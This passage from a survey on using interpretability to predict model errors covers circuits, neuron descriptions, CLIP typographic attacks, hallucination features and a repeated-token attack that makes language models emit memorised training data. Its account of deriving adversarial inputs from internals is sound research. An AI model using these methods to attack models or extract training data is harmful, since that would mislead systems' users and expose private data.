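| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% | 7.1 |
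| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% | 5.6 |

The lift here compares the shares of failed pairs, and it is very high for Qwen2.5-Math because that model failed only 1% of the control pairs.

A model that tossed a coin for each solution would get 25% of the pairs right, and three of the four models did worse. Qwen2.5-Math failed almost entirely by accepting wrong solutions, as predicted, rather than by rejecting correct ones. It must have accepted nearly all the correct solutions in the controls to score 99.0% on them, and the correct solutions are of the same kind in both columns.

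The component check also supports the explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran each model on solutions with the repeated error, but replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the equation was wrong. All four models then detected many more of the errors. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not have this effect. The experiment shows that the consistency heads can control the verdict, but it exaggerates their normal influence because the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three.

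All four models gave the correct sum every time they were asked to complete the equation themselves, but they seem to compute it too late for the consistency heads to use. Those heads are in the early and middle layers, while linear probes could mostly recover the correct sum only from the later ones. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which the probes had significant success in the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting repeated errors. This fits the explanation, though with only four models it could be a coincidence.

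The researchers then made the correct sum available earlier in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the residual stream from layer 22, where the sum is present, back in at layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much.

All these problems add two single digits to give a result between 10 and 19, so two results can differ only in their second digit. Longer calculations could test for the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct solution. For example, "5 + 8 = 13. Jane gives away 3, so she has 10 apples" is correct even though 13 and 10 differ. A model that only checks whether the two numbers match should reject this solution, while one that redoes the arithmetic should accept it.

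## Features that respond to the wrong cue in image and language models

If a model accepts "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" because 16 appears in both sentences, it is relying on a cue that usually accompanies a valid solution. Image and language models contain many components that respond to cues like this. A researcher who knows what activates such a component can add the cue to an input where it is misleading and predict the model's mistake.

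The method has three steps:

1. Find out what activates the component, usually by checking which inputs in a large collection activate it most.
2. Find out which outputs it raises. In an image classifier, these are the scores of particular classes.
3. Add the cue to an input with a different correct answer.

GPT-2's year circuit causes errors in a similar way, but nobody has worked out what activates it, which is the information step 1 provides. However, these explanations usually cover one neuron or feature among thousands, so it is hard to predict whether the cue will outweigh the rest of the input. They can be used to predict which wrong answer the output will move towards, but not whether the model will give that answer.

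### Patches chosen from an activation atlas

Image researchers were building failures this way three years before Wang and colleagues published the name-prediction circuit. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They mapped what one of its layers responds to as follows:

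1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activity at one random spot in each.
2. They arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the records in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average activity.
4. They estimated how much the activity in each cell raises or lowers the score of each class.

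The resulting atlas has regions that look like fur, sand, printed text or fruit, and each cell is labeled with the class it supports most.

The atlas also shows where two classes share a cue. In one middle layer, the cells that contribute to "fireboat" look like windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, but the background easily distinguishes the two classes, since streetcars have buildings behind them. If the network relies on this difference, replacing the street behind a streetcar with water should push it towards "fireboat".

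Carter and colleagues report that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale can change the network's label to "great white shark", presumably because the red stitching looks like a mouth full of teeth. A blog post by the hardware company Exxact describes another of their patches. The features that distinguish "scuba diver" from "snorkel" were close to features that looked like parts of a locomotive, so the researchers pasted in a piece of a train, and the network classified a snorkeler as a scuba diver.

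Probably no one would have tried a baseball without the atlas, which counts in the method's favour. But "great white shark" is a natural second choice for a large grey animal in the sea, so covering part of the whale with any object might lower the "grey whale" score enough to make "great white shark" the top label. A tennis ball of the same size in the same place would be a good control. If the network still labelled that image "grey whale", the baseball's stitching would be a much more likely cause of the switch to "great white shark".

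The atlas contains only the kinds of activity that occurred in the sampled photographs, so it can't show how the network responds to very different images. The estimated effects are also less reliable in earlier layers. The class scores are a linear function of the activity in the last layer, but in earlier layers the estimate is an approximation, averaged over many different surroundings. A patch that works in one photograph may therefore fail in another.

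### Copy-paste examples

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons with logical formulas instead of pictures. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classified scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where it was most active and searched for a combination of labelled concepts that covered the same regions. One neuron's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

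Each description's score is the area it shares with the neuron divided by the area that either one covers. If a neuron covers 50 pixels, a description covers 100, and they share 30, the score is 30 / (50 + 100 − 30) = 0.25. The average score was 0.059 for descriptions with one concept and 0.099 for those with up to ten, so even the longer descriptions match their neurons only roughly.

Better descriptions can still improve predictions. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. A researcher who had only the label "bullring" would have had no reason to test the neuron on a tennis court.

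These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the connecting weights show which classes each neuron supports. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the score for "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in such a scene blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron contributes to the score for "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

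The blue water also misled other networks trained on the same scenes, but the igloo did not. Mu and Andreas therefore attribute the first error to a bias in the training data and the second to a quirk of ResNet-18. The igloo error is better evidence about ResNet-18's water neuron. The other networks don't contain that neuron, although they may have learned similar ones, so it can't fully explain an error they all make.

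The researchers also varied the size and position of the pasted images. The igloo patch worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but a patch meant to turn "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable.

They then applied the method to a language model that compares two sentences. The model has to say whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Many of its neurons respond to particular words, and Mu and Andreas edited sentences to exploit four of them:

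| Cue | Edit | Correct answer after the edit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in the second sentence | Change "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Words related to "couch" in the second sentence | Add "near a couch" to a sentence about women at a table | Neutral | Contradiction |
| "Sitting" in the second sentence only | Delete the detail that a woman is reaching into a golf hole | Neutral | Contradiction |
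| "Inside" in the second sentence | Change "station" to "pool" in the first sentence | Neutral | Entailment |

The edits with "nobody" and "couch" add the cue and produce a new wrong answer. The other two edits keep the cue but remove the real reason for the original answer, and the model still gives that answer.

A neuron's weights show how much its activation changes the logit of each class. The "nobody" neuron has a weight of 0.047 on contradiction, −0.053 on neutral and −0.117 on entailment. An activation of 10 would raise the contradiction logit by 10 × (0.047 + 0.053) = 1.0 relative to neutral, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The logit would rise by 1.64 relative to entailment. Whether this changes the model's answer depends on the other neurons in the layer.

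A researcher could have predicted some of these errors without examining the model's internals. "Nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so counting words would have been enough to suggest the "nobody" edit. The neuron's description adds evidence that the model learned this association and identifies a component to test. If removing the neuron's contribution restored the right answer, that would show the neuron was responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof.

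They also calculated the model's accuracy on the inputs that activate each neuron, a measurement that doesn't depend on hand-picked examples. In the sentence model, accuracy tended to be lower for the neurons that the formulas described best (correlation −0.60), while in the scene classifier it tended to be higher (0.31). A simple rule about words is a poor way to compare two sentences, but detecting water is a sensible way to identify a swimming hole. A well-described neuron is therefore a promising place to look for errors only if its cue is an unreliable sign of the right answer.

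### Written words that change the answer

CLIP is a widely used family of image models trained on pictures and their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. Words visible in a picture are probably a useful cue during training, because captions often repeat them.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described CLIP neurons that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. If such a neuron contributes to the classification "iPod", a handwritten label with that word should have much the same effect as a picture of the device. When Goh and colleagues put an "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

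The wrong answer is predicted in advance from the written word, so the model is unlikely to match it by accident. A suitable control is a label of the same size with a word that names none of the candidate classes, since it covers just as much of the apple.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the circuit behind these errors. They remove connections between an image model's components one at a time, keeping only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. To find the part responsible for a typographic attack, they compare each component's activity on pictures with and without the misleading text. The average difference gives a direction associated with the attack, and they subtract the activity in that direction when the model classifies a new picture.

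Żukowska and colleagues report that intervening on the circuit defends CLIP against typographic attacks, which is good evidence that the circuit carries the misleading signal. But the attacks were already known, so they don't count as predictions. The circuit could still suggest new tests. If it carries the meaning of a word, a translation of that word that CLIP learned in training should also mislead the model, and the same intervention should prevent the error. If it responds only to particular letter shapes, neither should happen.

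### Images built from neuron descriptions

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automatically generated images meant to mislead CLIP and counted how many did. They relied on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron's description includes both "yacht" and "cabriolet", so a yacht in an image might push CLIP's output towards cars.

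CLIP's neurons have almost no direct effect on its output, and removing one reveals little because others compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured the effect that passes from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. They found that each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images and mostly pointed in a single direction. CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space, so they could describe this direction as a weighted sum of words.

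To make CLIP mistake a ship for a truck, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. They chose the 100 neurons whose directions most affect the choice between the two classes.
2. They scored 30,000 common English words by how strongly these neurons connect them with "truck", and kept the top 25.
3. They had a language model write descriptions of scenes that contain a ship and some of these words but nothing related to trucks.
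4. They gave ten of the descriptions to an image generator, which made ten pictures from each.
5. They removed any pictures that contained a truck or lacked a ship.

Step 2 scores each word by multiplying its weight in each neuron's description by that neuron's push towards "truck", then adding up the results. If a word has a weight of 0.6 in a neuron that pushes towards "truck" by 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 in one that pushes away from it by 0.2, its score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28.

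Gandelsman and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives. The first used 100 random neurons. The second used no neurons, only the words whose vectors were closest to the difference between the two class captions. The third described each neuron by its total effect on the output, measured by mean ablation. The table gives the number of successful images out of 100, averaged over three runs.

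| Correct class → predicted error | Chosen neurons | Random neurons | Similar words | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 9.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The average lift is about 17 over random neurons and 4.6 over similar words. The comparison with similar words matters more because it tests whether the neurons add anything beyond the class captions. The neurons do seem to add something, although the result for birds and frogs is unclear. The standard deviations there were 4.5 for the chosen neurons and 2.9 for similar words, so the gap of three images could easily be chance. None of the alternatives searches directly for images that mislead CLIP, so the comparison doesn't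 show whether a black-box search would find the same failures.

The hit rate is under 10% for four of the five pairs. Some misses have little to do with the neurons, because the language model sometimes leaves out the object or the misleading words, and the image generator sometimes ignores part of a description. If the images removed by hand still count towards the 100, they lower the rate further. Neurons can also suppress one another, which the method does not account for.

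Checking whether the chosen neurons were active on each image would help separate these causes. Gandelsman and colleagues did a related check, mapping which parts of the picture supported the wrong answer. In their examples, the added objects contributed most and the real object least. This supports the choice of cue, but it doesn't show that the added objects caused the wrong answer through the chosen neurons.

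They also suggest using such attacks to measure how good an explanation is, since a better explanation should produce more successful attacks. Developers could also use what they learn about these failures in safety training.

### Familiar names and invented facts

In language models, a familiar name can act as a misleading cue. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a circuit that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress a default refusal to answer. The circuit works roughly as follows:

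1. A question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which lead it to apologise and decline.
2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen this response.
3. A familiar name or topic activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer.

The circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, but the right response depends on whether the model has learned the particular fact. The two usually go together, and the explanation predicts errors where they don't:

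| Name | Requested fact | Circuit's response | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Learned | Answer | Answer |
| Familiar | Not learned | Answer | Decline |
| Unfamiliar | Not learned | Decline | Decline |
| Unfamiliar | Learned | Decline | Answer |

So the model should invent facts about familiar people and sometimes decline questions it could have answered about obscure people. The explanation doesn't predict which fact the model will invent. Once nothing prevents an answer, the model will presumably give whichever one seems most plausible.

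In their example of an invented fact, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said that it couldn't name one with confidence. The second question is a reasonable control because only the name changes.

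The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, but only weakly compared with a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. When they activated them in the question about Batson, the model invented a paper. They also asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. The model normally declined to answer, but with the "known answer" features activated, it named an apparently random sport.

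These interventions show that the features can control whether the model answers. They are weaker evidence of how much the features matter in normal use, because the researchers had to change the features by large amounts compared with their usual activity. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline, so the three steps above leave out part of the mechanism.

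In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) present similar evidence from other models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into interpretable features, and found features that respond to whether the model can recall facts about an entity. They report that changing these features can make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones.

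The forum post reports tests of the mechanism in Gemma 2 2B in more than one language. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the features that control whether it answers still work as usual. This fits the prediction well, since the familiar name leads the model to answer even though the answer is wrong.

The Karpathy question is a single case, which the researchers present as a naturally occurring error that they then explained. Measuring a hit rate would require many questions of all four kinds in the table, and separate measurements of the model's familiarity with each name and its knowledge of each fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) uses part of this design. It tests four Polish language models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 well-known names in each group, and examines whether the familiarity signal carries any information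 about the accuracy of the answers. The most useful questions for testing the prediction about invented facts would pair famous names with obscure facts, with equally obscure facts about unfamiliar names as controls.

### Repeated words and the attention sink

A language model asked to repeat one word indefinitely may eventually stop and write unrelated text. ChatGPT has even output memorised training data after long repetitions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the attention sink, a mechanism that models need to write fluently.

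A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no token is particularly relevant. Models typically put the spare attention on the first token, which contributes little to the result. In LLaMa-2-7B, this works roughly as follows:

1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the result marks it as the first.
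2. In the next layer, a pair of neurons responds to this mark by adding very large values to the token's residual stream.
3. Heads in later layers attend heavily to any token with such large values.

The first step depends on whether a token has any different tokens to attend to, not on its position. Normally, only the first token has none. After a long run of the word "poem", almost every available token is another "poem", so the head's output is nearly the same as for "poem" alone. The model then processes the repeated tokens as first tokens, and later heads give them far too much attention.

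The effect depends on how much attention is left for the rest of the prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, ten opening tokens followed by 1,000 repeats would receive 10 / 1,010 of it, or about 1%. Yona and colleagues prove that the opening's influence approaches zero as the repeats continue. A head that attends more to tokens other than the repeated one would give the opening more than an even share, which may be why the effect takes so many repeats. In their tests, it took about 450 repeats in LLaMa-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMa-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

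Unexpectedly, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create attention sinks in LLaMa-2. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it only covers the limit as the number of repeats grows, but it would be wrong to predict that every word will cause the failure after 1,000 repeats. These words could serve as controls. If attention sinks cause the failure, the model should be able to keep repeating "dust" beyond the point where it fails to repeat "poem".

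Yona and colleagues also derived a new kind of failure. In LLaMa-2, different first-layer heads handle different groups of tokens. One group consists largely of word beginnings such as "Sch" and "Com", and another includes "elements" and "description". If a head can't distinguish the tokens in its group, then two different tokens from that group should create an attention sink even when no token repeats.

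They tested this by measuring the size of each token's residual stream after the second layer's MLP, where a large value indicates an attention sink. The values were 18.4 and 16.5 for "Sch Com", and 19.0 and 14.3 for "elements description", far above those for ordinary tokens. The second number in each pair is the important one, because the first token in the input would have a large value anyway. A useful control would be a mixed pair such as "Sch description", where the second token's value should stay small if the effect depends on both tokens coming from the same group.

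These measurements support the predicted change inside the model, but they don't show how often it leads to a wrong output. Yona and colleagues did not measure a success rate for this attack, because it is hard to establish whether a model's output comes from its training data. Counting how often the model abandons its instructions would be easier. The prediction also applies only to LLaMa-2. The other models have similar sink neurons, but their first layers work differently.

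The proposed fix targets the neuron that produces the large values. It stores the neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no attention sink, and uses this value at every later position. The first token keeps its attention sink, but repeated tokens can no longer create new ones. In an example with LLaMa-1, the patched model kept repeating the word "company" as instructed.

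Yona and colleagues call the fix's effect on other tasks negligible. That is fair for LLaMa-2, whose scores on five standard benchmarks rose by an average of 0.2 points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the fix may slightly reduce its performance on other tasks. LLaMa-1 changed little on four of the benchmarks but lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

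The fix assumes that the second token is ordinary, which suggests another failure. If "Sch Com" came at the start of the input, with no start marker before it, the second token would already be an attention sink. The patch would then store the wrong value and copy it to every later position. This is a prediction from the published code, not a reported result, but it would be easy to test.

### From failures back to components

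A researcher can also start with the failures and look for the components that cause them. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) propose this because inspecting a circuit for weaknesses by hand is slow and takes a lot of experience. They demonstrate it on GPT-2 small with three-letter acronyms, where the model should complete "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O".

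Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and measure performance by the logit difference between the correct letter and the highest-scoring wrong one.
2. Find the circuit for the task by patching.
3. Search for adversarial samples, which are slightly altered prompts that the model gets wrong.
4. Calculate how much each component in the circuit adds to or subtracts from the correct letter's score on these prompts, then study the ones that lower it.

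The search in step 3 starts from a prompt that the model answers correctly, and the researcher chooses which words may change. Words can't change gradually, so the method adjusts the vectors that represent them in the direction that makes the error more likely, repeatedly matching the vectors to the nearest real tokens.

García-Carrasco and colleagues don't need to guess a cue in advance, so they could find weaknesses that nobody would have derived from the circuit. But their method doesn't test the explanation. Every adversarial sample is an error by construction, so the hit rate is 100% whatever the circuit does, and any explanation of the errors comes afterwards.

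The last step can also identify the wrong component. When a repeated "Mary" causes an error in the S-inhibition heads of the name-prediction circuit, the name movers write "John" to the output, so measuring direct contributions would point to them even though the error arose earlier. Path patching from the adversarial prompt to the original one could trace the error to its source.

A researcher would have to apply such a finding to new inputs to turn it into a prediction. Suppose many of the altered prompts end in a word beginning with R, and one head consistently lowers the score of "R". The researcher could write new phrases whose last word begins with R, predict errors on them, and use similar phrases whose last word begins with another letter as controls. If the errors occurred mainly on the R phrases and disappeared when the researcher corrected that head's output, the test would confirm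 the vulnerability on prompts that the search did not select.

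## Predicting the errors models make on ordinary inputs

Researchers built or searched for most of the failures described so far, but models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. The three-step algorithm doesn't predict GPT-2 small's occasional errors on standard name-prediction prompts. The circuit could still reproduce them, because its heads carry out the algorithm only approximately and might go wrong on the same prompts as the full model.

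### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits with models separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

They generated 100,000 name-prediction prompts, and GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on 884 of them. They then tested four circuits on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 right answers. Wang and colleagues had found one of these circuits by hand. The others came from automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning), which decide which edges of the network to keep. With mean ablation, the results were as follows:

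| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error must give the right name. The circuit found by hand therefore gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts where the model fails.

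A single agreement score would hide this. When results are weighted by how often the model is right and wrong, the hand-found circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts. A rule that always outputs the indirect object would agree on 99.1%, because the model is right that often, but would reproduce none of the model's errors.

All three automated methods look for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, whether or not the model is correct. However, the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts the methods learned from, so a circuit could fail to reproduce these errors and still match the model almost as well overall.

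Zhang and colleagues checked whether this rarity explains the low error agreement. Gemma-2 2B gets 38% of the discovery examples wrong on a set of multiple-choice science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Rarity can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

They also changed ACDC's objective on the name task so that errors made up half the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 ordinary prompts, those changes would mean about 245 more matches on errors and about 7,600 fewer on correct answers.

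The results also depend on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its correct agreement dropped to 91.2%. Some of the additional matches may reflect a less reliable circuit overall, since choosing between the names at random would reproduce half of the errors.

The results were better on a task in which a four-layer transformer completes the documentation of a Python function by choosing the next argument from 14 candidate names. The model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges gave the same wrong name on 69.4% of these errors, whereas a random choice would match about 7%. This is much stronger evidence than a match when there are only two names to choose from.

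The same circuit reproduced only 65.6% of the right answers, and its faithfulness was 0.65. The hand-found circuit for this task had an almost perfect faithfulness of 1.02 but an error agreement of 35.8%. Someone choosing between them by faithfulness would pick the one that reproduces about half as many errors.

### Close calls

When a model is wrong, its two highest-scoring answers often have similar scores, so a small disturbance can reverse their order. Ablation always causes some disturbance. A circuit might therefore miss an error just because the scores were close, even if it includes everything that caused the error.

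To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer on which the model's lead was almost the same, to within 0.1 logits. If closeness were the only problem, the circuit would reproduce both groups equally often. The next table shows the results with mean ablation:

| Task and circuit | All right answers | Matched right answers | Matched errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
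| Names, ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| Names, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.1% |
| Documentation, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

On the name task, closeness explains almost none of the gap for the hand-found circuit and about a third of the gap for EAP-IG. These circuits give the right name even when the model prefers the wrong name at least as strongly as it prefers the right one on other inputs. They apparently leave out something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

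On the science questions, the closeness of the model's decisions sometimes explains the whole gap between how often a circuit reproduces right answers and how often it reproduces errors. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers matched to those errors for closeness. This circuit reproduces close decisions poorly whether the model was right or wrong. On subtraction problems, only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable match, which is too few to conclude much.

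### Restoring what the circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then looked for components missing from the hand-found circuit. The search could add a new head or an existing head at another position, which gave 3,574 possible additions.

The search used gradients to pick candidates, tested them on the training prompts, and kept the additions that reproduced the most errors. It penalised large extensions and any that lowered correct agreement by more than half a percentage point. The final version added 63 head-position pairs, more than tripling the circuit's size.

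They fixed this extension and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong:

| Version | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Original circuit plus a bias towards the subject | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Random extensions of similar structure | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) | – |
| Selected extension | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The bias adds a fixed amount to the repeated name's score on every prompt, to test whether the extended circuit is merely more likely to choose that name. Since the bias reproduced far fewer of the model's errors while losing as many right answers, the 63 additions must help to identify which prompts the model gets wrong. The random extensions show that adding almost anything makes the circuit match the model somewhat better, but even the best of them matched it much less closely than the 63 additions did.

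The improvement also held with resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search's half-point limit. The drop in correct agreement may therefore be a little larger than the main test suggests.

The extended circuit would still give many false alarms if used to predict the model's errors. It gave the wrong name on 169 of the 225 prompts that the model got wrong, but also on about 276 that the model got right. The model was therefore wrong on only 38% of the prompts where the extended circuit gave the wrong name, compared with about 16% for the original circuit.

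### How an object can change the name

The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced how the added components caused them. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Courtney". The word "bone" seems to contribute to the error roughly as follows:

1. Some of the added heads retrieve information from the position of "bone".
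2. This information changes how the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name, read the second "Courtney".
3. The altered signal reaches the name movers' queries, and they attend more to "Courtney" and copy it to the output.

To test the last step, the researchers took the altered inhibition signal from the extended circuit and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, so its name movers can make most of these mistakes when they receive the altered signal.

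To test the role of the object, they replaced the information that the added heads retrieve from it with the corresponding information from a prompt about a "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt and the attention weights unchanged. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through these heads, though the remaining 39 corrections must have another cause.

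Errors can also start with the names themselves. A head attends more to an earlier token when its query better matches that token's key, a vector computed from the residual stream at that token. The extension restores five first-layer heads at the indirect object's position, and their output changes the key that the name movers later use to find it. As a result, the ordinary name movers attend less to the correct name, while the negative name movers attend more to it and lower its score. In one example, this makes GPT-2 small score "Vanessa" above "Katie".

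Inserting only the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none, which is good evidence that the effect depends on how the model represents the correct name. The other route reproduced 120 errors. The two counts add up to 155, which is 18 more than the total number of errors, so either route alone was enough on at least 18 prompts.

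These experiments explain the errors after the fact. Zhang and colleagues did not work out why a bone affects the S-inhibition heads differently from a snack, so their account does not predict which other objects will cause errors. The earlier search for prompts on which the circuit and model diverge also pointed to particular gifts, such as kisses and necklaces. Researchers could test the effect of the object directly by putting many objects into otherwise identical sentences and measuring the full model's error rate for each. They could then predict which objects would cause errors with a new set of names.

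A single circuit for a whole task may also be too coarse to predict errors. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each name-prediction prompt and grouped similar circuits together. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended mainly on the prompt's wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither property divided them cleanly.

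Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the models answered correctly. Tracing GPT-2 small's errors would show whether the model uses an unusual circuit when it fails, or the usual one with slightly different inputs.

### Why accuracy is 99% in one study and 80% in another

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also studied GPT-2 small's errors on the name task. The model was right on only 239 of their 300 prompts (79.7%), compared with about 99% in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

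The most likely reason is that the studies scored the model differently. The studies with 99% accuracy compare only the scores of the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write its own continuation and counted it as correct only if it began with the indirect object. If GPT-2 small writes "the" or "her", it fails their test, even if it scores Mary well above John. The right name gets only about half of the probability on average, which would explain why another word often scores higher.

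Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts about the keys (93.3%), compared with 19 of 255 prompts (7.5%) about the other seven objects. In five runs with different random prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%.

Common English phrasing may explain these failures better than anything about names. "Gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If GPT-2 small wrote "the", it didn't choose the wrong person. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two names on the same prompts would show whether it favors the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have released the model's answers, so anyone can check what it wrote.

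### What a feature called "cryptographic keys" predicts

A method can also forecast that an answer will be wrong without predicting which wrong answer the model will give. The usual score for such forecasts is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

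Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small for predictors of failure by comparing each feature's average activation on failures and on successes. The feature with the largest difference, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", had an average activation about 56 times as high on failures as on successes. That feature alone predicted failures with an AUC of 0.839.

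It is tempting to conclude that thoughts of encryption interfere with the name circuit, and the researchers initially read the result in a similar way. They then ran three checks:

- They removed the feature's contribution on the 45 prompts about keys. If it had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it went from three right answers to two.
- They trained a classifier on the raw residual stream. Its AUC was 0.929, about the same as the 0.927 for the 100 best features, so the features didn't improve the forecast.
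- They repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts. The same feature came out on top only once.

The feature was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. The prompts about keys also included 42 failures and 3 successes. A program that only checked for the word "keys" would therefore have an AUC of (42/61 + 236/239) / 2 = 0.838, practically the same as the feature's.

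This forecast relies only on correlation. It doesn't explain how the model chooses a name, and most of its success comes from one word. On the prompts without keys, only five features differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146. Only 19 failures remained, so there may have been too little data to find more.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism produced the answer

Researchers can also predict errors directly from an explanation, by checking whether the model is solving a new problem in the way the explanation describes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed two methods for this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

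One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The explanation, which earlier researchers had established, says that the model works out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the results. Huang and colleagues locate the part of the model's activity that carries an intermediate result like this. Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

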